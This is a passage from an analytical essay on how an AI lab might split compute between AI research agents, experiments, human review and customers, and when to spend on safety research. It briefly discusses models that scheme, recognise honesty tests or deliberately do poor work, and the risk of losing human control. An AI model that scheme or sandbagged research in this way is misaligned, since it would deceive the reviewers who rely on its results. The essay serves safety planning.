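| Fine-tuning mid-sized models | 8 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 20% |
| Training large models | 100 | 4,900 | 490,000 | 2% |

The April experiment roughly matches the third row. If its agents also used about $4 of tokens an hour, the other $18 would have bought nine GPU-hours.

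If the lab doesn't know *g* and splits the million evenly, it gets 125,000 agent-hours and 250,000 GPU-hours. Agents that fine-tune mid-sized models would need a million GPU-hours, so the GPU-hours would run out with three quarters of the agent-hours unused. Agents that train small models would need only 125,000 GPU-hours, so the agent-hours would run out with half the GPU-hours unused. An even split would use up both only if the agents needed two GPU-hours per agent-hour, because two GPU-hours cost the same as one agent-hour.

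Fixed ratios are a simplification, since agents with fewer chips would plan smaller experiments. In Greenblatt's formula from earlier, where labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, the best split gives 55% of the pool to inference at any prices. But the 0.55 exponent applies to speeding up researchers rather than adding more of them. If research labour grows only with the number of agents to the power 0.3, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume, the exponent on agents falls to 0.165 and the best share for inference falls to about 27%.

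A large lab can buy a great deal of research labour from AI agents. The low estimate for what Anthropic's safety research used in a single quarter is $300 million. At $20 per agent-hour, including the cost of running experiments on eight chips, that would buy 15 million agent-hours, or about 7,500 years of full-time work. People could check only a tiny part of the results themselves.

### Why cheaper labour makes chips scarcer

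If a human researcher is paid $150 an hour and uses eight chips that cost $16 an hour together, the chips are about a tenth of the total cost. If an agent that costs $4 an hour replaces the researcher, the total falls to $20 an hour and the chips are four fifths of it. A manager who wants more research now has to think first about getting chips, rather than about hiring as before.

The total demand for chips also rises. A hundred researchers working a 40-hour week cost $600,000 and, at eight chips each, use 32,000 GPU-hours. The same $600,000 would buy 150,000 agent-hours, which, at the same eight chips each, would need 1.2 million GPU-hours. That would keep about 7,100 chips running full-time that week, instead of 190. Without the extra chips, most of the agents couldn't run experiments.

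Reducing the price of agents further would help little. If an agent-hour fell from $4 to $1, a lab fine-tuning mid-sized models could buy only 18% more research with the same budget, because each hour would still require $16 of chips. The lab would also need 18% more experiment compute.

Better judgement, by contrast, reduces the number of experiments needed to answer a question. At 2.3 times the efficiency, a study that took 1,000 GPU-hours takes about 430. A lab with few questions to study can give back the chips it no longer needs, but a lab with many has a reason to ask for more compute, because it can answer more questions per GPU-hour. Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency on one chip running one experiment at a time, so a lab that runs hundreds in parallel may see a different gain.

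Harder problems will also need longer experiments. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. They point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each method needed 1,000 GPU-hours, the 1,601 methods in their study would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours.

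### When inference compute would run out first

Inference is the binding constraint only if agents have plenty of useful thinking to do for each GPU-hour of experiments. This is clearly true of theory, and may be true of reading training data or studying a finished model's neurons. It can also be true of small experiments. A TasteVal attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 was for the H100, so tokens cost at least 1.8 times as much as the GPU.

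It would also be true if agents needed far more tokens. If inference cost $40 an hour instead of $4, an agent with eight chips would spend 71% of its budget on inference. More capable models could cost that much, and so could agents that each direct several others.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether thinking could replace experiments by making Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and set conditions for stopping experiments early. It used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but total cost rose by 53%, and the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

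The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt and would save at most $28 of the $100 of chip time, so it wasn't worth it for these tasks. But the same amount of thinking would pay for itself in any project with more than about $500 of experiment compute, if it saved the same share of that compute. Most of the projects priced in earlier sections cost far more than that. A lab short of experiment compute should therefore try giving its agents more time to think before it looks for more chips.

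Agents could save even more compute if they could predict results well enough to skip some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that random noise allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030. But these experiments were small, and the models had earlier results to work from. The surprising results that matter most in alignment research are probably the hardest to predict.

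Outsiders can't tell whether inference compute or experiment compute is scarcer inside the labs. Cunningham and colleagues treat the two as separate inputs to research, either of which could limit it, but they found no public data on how much labs spend on inference for research. A lab can test which is scarcer by giving some agents twice the tokens and others twice the GPU-hours on the same alignment problem. If the two increases cost the same, the lab should put its next chips toward whichever improves the results more.

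## Judging the results of automated research

AI agents can already produce alignment results faster than people can check them. However well a lab divides its chips between agents and experiments, at some point more compute may only add results that nobody can safely rely on. That point comes sooner when more of the work needs human judgement.

### Scores and judgement

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has criteria for success that experts agree on, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for a specified experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though people may still judge the answers well. For example, almost anyone can check whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to define what a bus looks like. The problematic fuzzy tasks are those that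 people systematically misjudge.

Alignment researchers have to make many judgment calls, such as what to measure, how to interpret odd results, and whether a method that works on today's models will work on stronger ones. Capability researchers can usually train a model, test it on a benchmark and adjust. But alignment researchers can't safely test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much they can conclude from each one.

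Automated research has so far done best on tasks with results that are easy to measure. Chen and colleagues caution that their results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Takes on automating alignment* recommends looking for more alignment tasks with a metric, since models do well when they can see their own progress. The post also suggests that people could have beaten the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment if they had run as many experiments as the agents did.

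In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (March 2026) predicted that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. For turning a vague concern into a precise question, Africa expected only about a twofold improvement and no step change within 18 months. Three of the five research agendas on Africa's team hadn't yet found the right precise questions. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that AI systems can easily generate ideas, but that telling the good ones from the bad is harder.

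Mistakes in research done by AI may also be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. Some are errors a human colleague wouldn't make. The AI Security Institute gives the example of an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A misaligned system might also do poor work on purpose, and reviewers would then need to be more rigorous.

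### Fifty checks a week

Suppose agents produce 1,000 results a week and reviewers can check 50. Of the 1,000, 700 are right and 200 contain ordinary mistakes, such as a bug or a lucky random seed, which reviewers always find when they check. The other 100 are also wrong, because they all rely on an honesty test that models can recognise, but reviewers don't notice this problem.

The lab can give its reviewers a random sample of results, or it can filter the results first. The rates below are invented, but they illustrate what more compute can and can't do. An AI checker that reads every result finds half of the ordinary mistakes. Repeating every experiment finds 90% of them but doubles the compute per result. Neither filter finds the flawed honesty test. Repeating the experiments with a different test finds 90% of the ordinary mistakes and half of the results that the flawed test spoiled.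 The AI checker and exact repeats each throw out 10% of the correct results, and repeats with a different test throw out 20%.

| Filter before people check 50 | Results left, 1,000 runs | Results left, 2,000 runs | Share wrong | Approved by people | Share of approved that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 30% | 40 | 12.5% |
| AI checker | 830 | 1,660 | 24% | 44 | 13.7% |
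| Repeat with the same test | 375 | 750 | 16% | 49 | 13.7% |
| Repeat with a different test | 315 | 630 | 11% | 48 | 8.2% |

With random checking, doubling the compute adds 1,000 unchecked results, but the number that people approve stays at 40. The sample still lets the lab estimate the batch's error rate, and 50 checks give about as precise an estimate for 10,000 results as for 1,000. But the estimate would be too low, because reviewers would find mistakes in about 20% of the sample when 30% of the results are wrong.

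With an AI checker, more compute produces more usable results, though about a quarter of them are wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which ideas to try next, but it would be far too high for deciding whether to release a dangerous model. In the online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter suggests that a good interface could help people find the useful part of automated research. Running many agents in parallel could then be worthwhile even if people trusted each result less than a human colleague's.

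The AI checker and the exact repeats slightly raise the share of approved results that are wrong, because they remove mistakes that the reviewers would have caught anyway, along with some correct results. Only a different test lowers that share, but with 2,000 runs, it leaves the lab with 560 correct results instead of 1,400. I would still use extra compute to run a different test on any result that a safety decision depends on, and leave exploratory work unrepeated.

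The lab could also hire more reviewers. If a check takes eight hours at $150 an hour, checking all 1,000 results would cost $1.2 million a week, or about $16 million a quarter. That is 3% to 5% of what Anthropic may spend on compute for safety research. But it would take 200 full-time reviewers with good judgement, who are much harder to find than the money, and they would still miss the flawed honesty test.

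*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the most research that unlimited compute could produce while people still have to do some of the tasks:

maximum output ÷ output of people alone = (1 / *h*)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks, and must be below 1. If judging results is a tenth of the work and only people can do it, the maximum is 100 times the output of people alone when σ is 0.5, but only 10 times when σ is close to zero. The lower figure seems more realistic, because extra experiments are a poor substitute for knowing which ones to believe. More compute cannot raise this maximum while people do all the judging, but if AI reliably took over half of it, the maximum would double to 20 times.

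### Ten studies that share an assumption

Even if each result is correct on its own, an estimate of risk that combines them can be wrong. The AI Security Institute gives the example of ten papers that each find evidence that a model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than they appear.

As a hypothetical example of how much a shared theory matters, suppose a lab starts with a 20% chance that its model is scheming and runs ten studies based on the same theory. Each study would miss a scheming model 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 700,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case none of the studies could have detected scheming, the chance falls only to about one in 40. Another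 90 studies based on the same theory that also found nothing would leave it at about one in 40. If five of the original ten had used a different theory, with its own independent 10% chance of being false, the chance would be about one in 380.

Using compute to gather a second line of evidence can be far more valuable than using it to add to the first. Varied evidence may be harder to get with agents, because copies of one model share the same biases. Some shared assumptions will also have gone unnoticed.

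If a lab asks an agent to choose the few most important papers for people to read, it has to trust the agent's choice. The AI Security Institute proposes instead that an agent write a few new papers that capture what the whole body of research found. A second agent then reads only those papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions indicate a better summary. This could let people follow far more research than they can read, but a good summary will also contain any mistake the originals share.

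### Whether smarter AI removes the limit

Many plans for alignment assume that more capable AI will get around these problems. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, criticises this assumption. Nobody yet knows how to align human-level AI robustly, and frontier developers propose to have AI do the necessary research. The "big" version of this proposal, as the paper calls it, holds that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable the AI is. On that view, alignment research will speed up as models become more dangerous, because the same capabilities drive both. Some researchers and forecasters conclude that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

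The paper objects that useful progress also depends on institutional capacity, which a more capable model doesn't supply. It argues that structural barriers, not a shortage of intelligence, are the main limit on automated alignment research. If so, a lab can't count on alignment research speeding up as fast as the risks grow, and a plan that leaves most of the work to the critical period is mistaken.

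Other sources describe several obstacles that would fit this argument. Africa reports that Anthropic attributed the remaining limits on its automation to agents lacking context and tools, which the company was addressing with shared documents and better tooling. AI systems also have less published safety research than capabilities research to learn from, according to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*. Accountability is another obstacle. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm To Sustain Trustworthy Science*, Mo (2026) points out that peer review developed around human authors, whom others could question and punish. Mo thinks scientists' output is already outgrowing their ability to verify it, as rising submissions to machine-learning conferences suggest.

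At 50 checks a week, as in the example, reviewers could complete 1,300 to 2,600 checks in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, whether the agents produce 1,000 results a week or 100,000. A lab that wanted ten times as many checks would have to recruit and train more reviewers, and it might take a year before most of them could check results well.

I think the paper is right about research that depends on judgement, but it overstates the contrast with intelligence. On tasks with a clear score, the amount agents get out of each experiment has been rising quickly as they become more capable. More capable AI could also help build the missing capacity, for instance by documenting experiments or writing tools for reviewers, but it can't by itself give a lab good reason to trust the results.

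### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of solving the evaluation problem. His goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Evaluators would only have to judge work of about the quality that experts already produce, not the work of a superintelligence. People could also review the work as it appeared and intervene when they found a problem, without having to approve every step.

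Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate automated research. One is to examine the output, either directly or with help from other AIs. The other is to examine the process that produced it. People already do this when they trust a colleague's results partly because they know the colleague is honestly trying to get things right. For an AI, the equivalent evidence would come from studying how it behaves on tasks where people can check the answers, and from looking at its internal workings.

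When nobody can judge the output of automated research, evidence about the process that produced it matters most but is also hardest to confirm. For example, a lab might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that the lab can't measure whether this worked unless it can already recognise a better test.

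Carlsmith's optimism comes mainly from a comparison with other fields. Research is easiest to evaluate when the main question is whether a number improved, as in much capability research. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology or physics, experts also have to decide what a result means, but experiments and mathematics usually settle disputes eventually. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often never agree.

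Carlsmith puts most alignment experiments in the second group, where people have a good record of judging work. Companies will also want AI to cure diseases and design products, so they have commercial reasons to solve similar evaluation problems. Their solutions could come too late, though, if AI transforms capability research before it can do biology. Mistakes in those other fields may also matter less than mistakes in alignment.

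The AI Security Institute's researchers find the history of science less reassuring. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, and they gave up the idea only after later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. That delay did little harm, but a lab that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

Both sides accept that AI can help a great deal with experiments, and that combining the evidence into a judgement about safety is a conceptual task. They disagree mainly about how well people can do that task. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an AI as good as the best alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If he is right, people could do most of the remaining conceptual work themselves and use the AI to help with later problems.

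Carlsmith also suggests using automated experiments to improve evaluation itself, which seems the best use of compute if reviewers are the constraint. The AI Security Institute suggests experiments in which researchers take questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and measure which kinds of AI assistance bring the non-experts closest to the right answer. Researchers could also use finished projects that are too recent for the model to have seen, since the results are already known. If a method raised a reviewer's capacity from five reliable checks a week to ten, the lab in the example could check 100 results a week without hiring anyone.

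### Which research speeds up first

If AI speeds up capability research before alignment research, the models that need judging may improve faster than the methods for judging them. In the scenario described earlier, where capability research speeds up tenfold two years before alignment research does, capability researchers would make 20 years' worth of progress in those two years and alignment researchers about two. If AI then sped up both fields equally, alignment research would not catch up unless labs moved more of their resources to it.

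*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts roughly this order. It scores five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect how much AI could speed them up, then takes a weighted average. Safety research averages 5.21 and capability research 6.45. Writing software that turns models into agents scores highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04.

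The two factors with the largest weights are the quality of feedback and how far progress depends on labour rather than compute. For feedback, safety research averages 3.4 and capability research 7.5. For dependence on labour, safety research averages 8.1 and capability research 4.5, which favours safety research because AI mainly adds labour. Capability research leads by 1.24 points overall, but its lead would shrink to 0.06 if safety research had equally good feedback and nothing else changed. By these scores, difficulty in judging results accounts for nearly all of the lead.

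The scores are rough. They combine the essay's ratings with those of three AI models and reflect about a week's work, and the conclusion is sensitive to the weights. The order also varies within each field. AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities score higher than improvements to pretraining, which depend heavily on compute.

One commenter argues that the essay underestimates how hard it will become to measure progress in capability research. Once AIs do well on week-long tasks, researchers will need much longer tests, or a quicker substitute, to find out whether a new model is better. Researchers could still study many alignment questions with tasks that take minutes or hours. This would narrow capability research's advantage in getting feedback, though alignment researchers would still have to judge whether their short tasks measured the right thing.

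The essay suggests several ways to change the order. Researchers could build more model organisms and publish their failed experiments for AI systems to learn from. They could also write detailed research proposals now, so that agents have less to work out. A company could give its safety researchers a new model for a month before using it to improve capabilities. In the example of 50 checks, a month's head start would produce 4,000 more results but allow only about 200 more checks. The lab would therefore gain most by giving the agents problems whose answers people can easily verify.

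## When to spend: early or close to dangerous capability

A lab that has decided how much compute to give safety research over several years still has to decide when to spend it. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum share for safety that starts at perhaps 5% of compute and rises to perhaps 25%. Increasing safety's share as models become more dangerous, which many people find natural, is right for some safety work but more doubtful for research, because an early finding can reduce every later risk.

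### Reasons to wait

Today's models can do only limited harm, so a month of safety work seems to prevent less harm now than it would just before a lab trains a model that could escape human control.

Later models also resemble the dangerous ones more closely, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in later models. A related problem is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help. Ord (2014) calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*.

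The compute needed for research labour is falling too. If the efficiency that *TasteVal* measured kept doubling every three months, and efficiency in alignment research rose as fast, a lab that waited a year would get 16 times as much alignment research from each GPU-hour.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) partly fits this view. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was to move quickly to AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The pause would give safety researchers more time once the most relevant model exists. However, Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

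### Reasons to start early

A finding that makes every later model 10% less risky is worth more if the lab has it before training those models. So the fact that stakes will be higher later is not a reason to postpone research that will still be useful then.

Research that takes many sequential steps also needs to start early, because extra chips later can't make up for the lost time. Ord points out that work that sets a field's direction or helps it grow is especially valuable early, because later work builds on it.

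Late research is likely to be hurried, and reviewers would have time to check only a small part of it. Nobody knows exactly when dangerous models will arrive, so a lab that saves its main effort for the last few months before they arrive could start too late.

### Gan's 18-month scenario

Gan weighs some of these considerations in a model of a single lab. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If it keeps those shares, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. Its compute doubles every six months, growing eightfold over the period. Better models also speed up capability research, which by the end is ten times as fast for the same compute.

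The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its risk per month is

monthly risk = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the lab's best model, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The first term, *h*, is the risk from each month that a model of that capability is in use. The second, *k*, is the risk from each step to a more capable model, which doesn't depend on how fast the lab takes it. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later risk. With a 5% safety share, the lab adds about 0.086 a month. (The learning formula described earlier gives the rate for other shares.)

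The monthly risks add up to a total, *R*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*R*). Gan sets *R* at 1.39 for a lab that keeps its original shares, which makes the chance 75%.

Gan then lets the lab move more compute from serving customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than about 2.1 months' worth of services at the period's average level. Capability research keeps its 50%, so every new model still arrives on the same date. The table compares three schedules, assuming the lab starts with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

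| Safety share | Safety chips at the start | Just before month 12 | Just after month 12 | In month 18 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 14,800 | 59,000 | 59,000 | 118,000 | 58% |
| 25.8% until about month 12, then 5% | 25,800 | 103,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 52% |

Spending more of the safety compute early, or front-loading, lowers the chance of catastrophe more than a constant 14.8% share does, even though it uses about 5% less safety compute in total. The best schedule Gan found changes the share in up to twelve steps. It starts with more than a third of all compute going to safety, drops to 5% by about month 15, and leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. In a milder version of the scenario, where the original chance is 25%, the constant share lowers it to 16% and front-loading lowers it to 14%.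 Most of the improvement comes from spending more on safety, and the rest comes from better timing.

These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project put the risk at 75% and judged that much more careful development would cut it to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. If the pause instead cut the risk to 30%, the best front-loaded schedule would leave a risk of 43%, or 58% if the pause cut the risk only to 50%.

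### Why the model favours early spending

The next table, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows what changes during the 18 months if a lab keeps its original shares of compute. The third column is the share of the total risk that knowledge gained in that month could still reduce. The fourth is the value, relative to month 0, of the services customers lose when one percentage point of compute moves from them to safety. The last is roughly how fast safety research would have to become more productive for the lab to benefit from raising safety's share relative to customers' share.

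| Month | Capability (*F*) | Risk still ahead | Cost of a point taken from customers | Monthly productivity growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 97% | 1.6 | 9% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 89% | 2.7 | 14% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 76% | 4.0 | 26% |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0% | 8.6 | No rate is enough |

Three quarters of the risk comes in the last three months, so knowledge gained in month 11 is almost as useful as knowledge gained in month 1. Knowledge gained in month 17, however, comes too late to help with most of the risk.

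The value customers lose by giving up a percentage point of compute changes much more during the first year, because each point contains more chips as the fleet grows and better models get more out of every chip. In Gan's model, a percentage point of safety compute produces no more knowledge in month 12 than in month 0, although it contains four times as many chips. So the strong case for spending in the first months rests mostly on customers' compute becoming more valuable. The effect of knowledge on risk is only a reason to do the research before the last few months.

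Cheaper AI labour could change when it is best to spend. Gan finds that safety's share should still fall relative to customers' even if safety research became three times as productive over the period, or if early findings lost half their value by the end. If both happened, safety's share could rise relative to customers' for a while.

Faster improvement would have a larger effect. If efficiency with experiment compute doubles every three months, and safety research has square-root returns to compute as in Gan's model, the productivity of safety research grows by about 12% a month. That is above the rate in the table until about month 10. A lab that expected this would raise safety's share of compute relative to customers' for about ten months, then lower it. But alignment research may not improve so quickly, because it is harder to score.

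### Why growth models give the opposite answer

Economists have studied a similar choice for whole societies, and in their models the share spent on safety usually rises over time. In *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016), it rises because, as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as consistent with the evidence, since health's share of spending has risen sharply.

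Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applies the idea to catastrophes that could end civilisation:

annual risk = constant × consumption^ε ÷ safety^β

If ε is larger than β, doubling both consumption and safety raises the risk, so a society that keeps safety at a fixed share of a growing economy faces ever greater danger. But its members also get richer and want more protection. How much more they want depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, γ is 1.5 and a year of life is worth $80,000 to someone who consumes $20,000 a year. By the same formula, someone who consumes four times as much, $80,000 a year, values a year of life ten times as much, at $800,000.

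With γ above 1 and ε moderately larger than β, people and scientists keep moving into safety until nearly everyone works on it, and risk rises at first and then falls. But if safety is better at reducing risk than consumption is at increasing it, and extra consumption keeps most of its value, the best share to put into safety falls towards zero. If ε is much larger than β, catastrophe is inevitable whatever the share.

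Gan gives three reasons why the answers differ.

Gan's limit on lost services weights them equally at every date, so taking compute from customers counts as a larger loss as those services grow. In the growth models, by contrast, people who already consume a lot lose little by consuming somewhat less.

Gan assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, so knowledge gained late in that period is useful only briefly. If the danger continued, knowledge gained in month 17 would remain useful after month 18, and safety's share should fall more slowly. It should still fall if nothing else in the model changes.

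In Gan's model, the growth of knowledge depends on safety's share of compute. If part of that growth instead scaled with the square root of available compute, the growing fleet would no longer be a reason to spend early, though the other reasons would remain.

For a lab, the first assumption is probably the most important and the hardest to defend. Gan assumes the value of services grows with the square root of their quantity, but also cites estimates of demand for language models suggesting that extra use loses its value much faster. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the loss from taking a point of compute from customers is only 1.2 times as large in month 12 as in month 0, and 1.5 times as large in month 18. A lab would then have little reason to prefer month 1 to month 11. But the estimates are for the short run, and customers may find more uses for AI over time.

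The growth models are also a poor guide to an 18-month budget. Aschenbrenner's simulation covers 1,600 years, and a lab's customers won't become much wealthier in 18 months just because the lab has better AI models. The growth models support spending a rising share of a society's resources on safety over generations, but they don't show what a lab should do between one AI model and the next.

### Research and safeguards need different schedules

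The best timing is different for day-to-day safeguards, which protect people only while they run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) revised the growth model so that all safety spending works this way, with society giving up some consumption to make its technology safer only at that moment. They conclude that "safety is a luxury", worth sacrificing little for early on and much more for later.

At a lab, this describes monitoring and misuse classifiers better than research. At the risk levels in Gan's scenario, a monitor that halves risk while it runs would prevent about 22 times as much risk per month in month 15 as in month 0. But a finding that permanently cuts risk by 5% would prevent about a quarter less if it arrived in month 15 instead of month 0. The lab should therefore spend more on monitoring as danger rises, but do most of its research beforehand.

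Aschenbrenner's simulation has a similar split between producing existing safety goods and inventing better ones. Society first moves workers into production and only later moves scientists into invention. A lab with 18 months should probably reverse the order, because it needs the inventions before the danger arrives.

Readers can easily confuse the two schedules if a lab reports a single safety share. Suppose research falls from 20% of all compute to 10% while monitoring and other safeguards rise from 4% to 20%. The combined share rises from 24% to 30%, even though research's share has halved. If the lab has four times as many chips by then, its researchers still have twice as many as before.

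### Choosing a schedule

A constant share is a sensible default when a lab doesn't know how quickly research will improve or when dangerous models will arrive. The amount of compute still grows, reaching eight times its starting level by the end of Gan's scenario, and research managers can plan their hiring. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, describes one such proposal from the AI Futures Project. The proposal would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research.

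A rising share makes more sense for safeguards and for research that needs the newest models. It also makes sense when researchers can't yet use more compute or their productivity is growing very quickly. Another AI Futures Project proposal would produce a rising share indirectly, by capping each company's risk at 1% a month. In Gan's model, a lab that reaches the cap slows its capability research just enough to stay under it and moves the freed compute into safety research. At the risk Gan assumes, the cap would take effect after about six months.

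Spending more of the compute early is best for findings that will carry over to later models and for research with many steps that must be done in order. The main difficulty is using that much compute so soon. Gan's best schedule immediately raises safety's share from 5% to more than a third, about seven times as much compute, and assumes the lab can use it. Few teams would have that many experiments ready, or enough people to review the results. The lab would have to hire people, write proposals and build tools before the 18 months begin. Even the first month of Gan's scenario would come late in a five-year budget, since AI can already automate coding by then.

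Governments and charities can save money to spend later, whereas a lab can't save unused GPU-hours. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes a model in which donors should invest all their money while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, and spend about 3% of it a year once the expected date is within a few decades. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively recommended spending at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when funders were spending at most 3%. If a funder expects dangerous models within a few years, cheaper chips are a better reason to wait than investment returns, which would have little time to build up. But this only applies to experiments whose results would still arrive in time to use.

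## Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

In Gan's schedules, all the extra safety compute came from customers, and capability research kept half of the lab's chips. The lab could instead take the compute from capability research. A chip does the same safety work wherever it comes from, but the source affects when more dangerous models arrive.

If the lab takes the compute from customers, new models still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service. If it takes the compute from capability research, each new model arrives later. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare, but the lab also spends more months at each level of capability, and a model in use adds risk every month. Customers also wait longer for better models.

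### How much delay a cut causes

If the lab in Gan's scenario halves capability research, from 50% of its compute to 25%, the original 18 months become 22.1 months in the model, a delay of only 4.1 months.

Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so half the compute gives 71% of the speed. With a fleet that never grew, a schedule of 18 months would stretch to 25.5, a delay of 7.5 months. But the fleet doubles every six months, so the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later, harder stages. With both effects,

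months to completion = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ *m*)

where *m* is the square root of the new research share divided by the old one. When *m* is 1, the formula gives 18 months, and when *m* is 0.71, it gives 22.1.

### Which source costs customers less

Gan compares the two sources at a lab that already gives safety 14.8% of its compute, customers 35.2% and capability research 50%. Moving one more percentage point from capability research to safety delays completion by 0.11 months, or about three days. It also reduces total risk by 25% more than moving a point from customers would, because the extra time for safety research outweighs the longer exposure.

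How much the delay affects customers depends on what happens to the capability-research chips after completion. The lab then no longer needs capability research, so it could give those chips to customers, whose share would rise to 95%. If the chips don't suit customers' work, the customers' share would stay at 45%. The table converts Gan's results into days of average service during the 18 months.

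| Source of one more point for safety | Cut in total risk (*R*) | Days of service lost | Risk cut per day lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 6.9 | 0.0048 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% | 0.041 | 11.6 | 0.0036 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 0.041 | 6.5 | 0.0063 |

The two options do equal harm if customers would hold 63.5% of compute after completion. If they would hold more, taking the compute from them now does less harm, because a delay would keep them waiting for a large improvement. If they would hold less, it is better to take the compute from capability research.

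For a modest budget, the timing of alignment compute matters more than whether it comes from customers or capability research. When customers can't use the freed chips, the best constant split cuts capability research to 40.7% of compute and leaves a 55% chance of catastrophe, compared with 58% if the compute comes only from customers. Front-loading the compute, while still taking it only from customers, lowers the 58% to about 52%. The source matters more when the cuts are large. If customers may lose 69% of their services over the period, the best schedule that takes compute only from them leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe. Slowing research as well lowers this to 21%, even if customers could use every freed chip.

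### What moves the break-even point

| Change to Gan's assumptions | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 47% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116% |
| Extra services lose value faster (exponent of 0.25, not 0.5) | 240% |
| Extra services lose value more slowly (exponent of 0.75) | 43% |
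| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |

Above 95%, capability research is the cheaper source whatever customers can use, because safety keeps at least 5%.

When capability research has a large share of compute, losing one point delays it less, because that point is a smaller part of its effort. When safety learning depends little on compute, extra chips add little, but a slower pace still gives researchers more time. In the last row, safety research achieves so little that the longer exposure to each model adds more risk than the extra time removes, and taking a point from capability research reduces risk less than taking one from customers.

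With Gan's other assumptions, extra safety compute should come from capability research if that research has more than 64% of compute, and from customers if it has less. According to Gan's reading of Anthropic's filing, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62% and then at least 73% for everything else. The 2026 figure suggests that Anthropic should take the extra compute from capability research. However, "everything else" includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could still be below 64%.

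The earlier estimates of customers' demand support the same conclusion more strongly. If extra use loses value as quickly as they imply, taking compute from capability research would lose much less value than taking it from customers. The estimates are short-run, but together with the filing they are reasonable grounds for slowing capability research at a lab like Anthropic.

### Proposals to slow capability research

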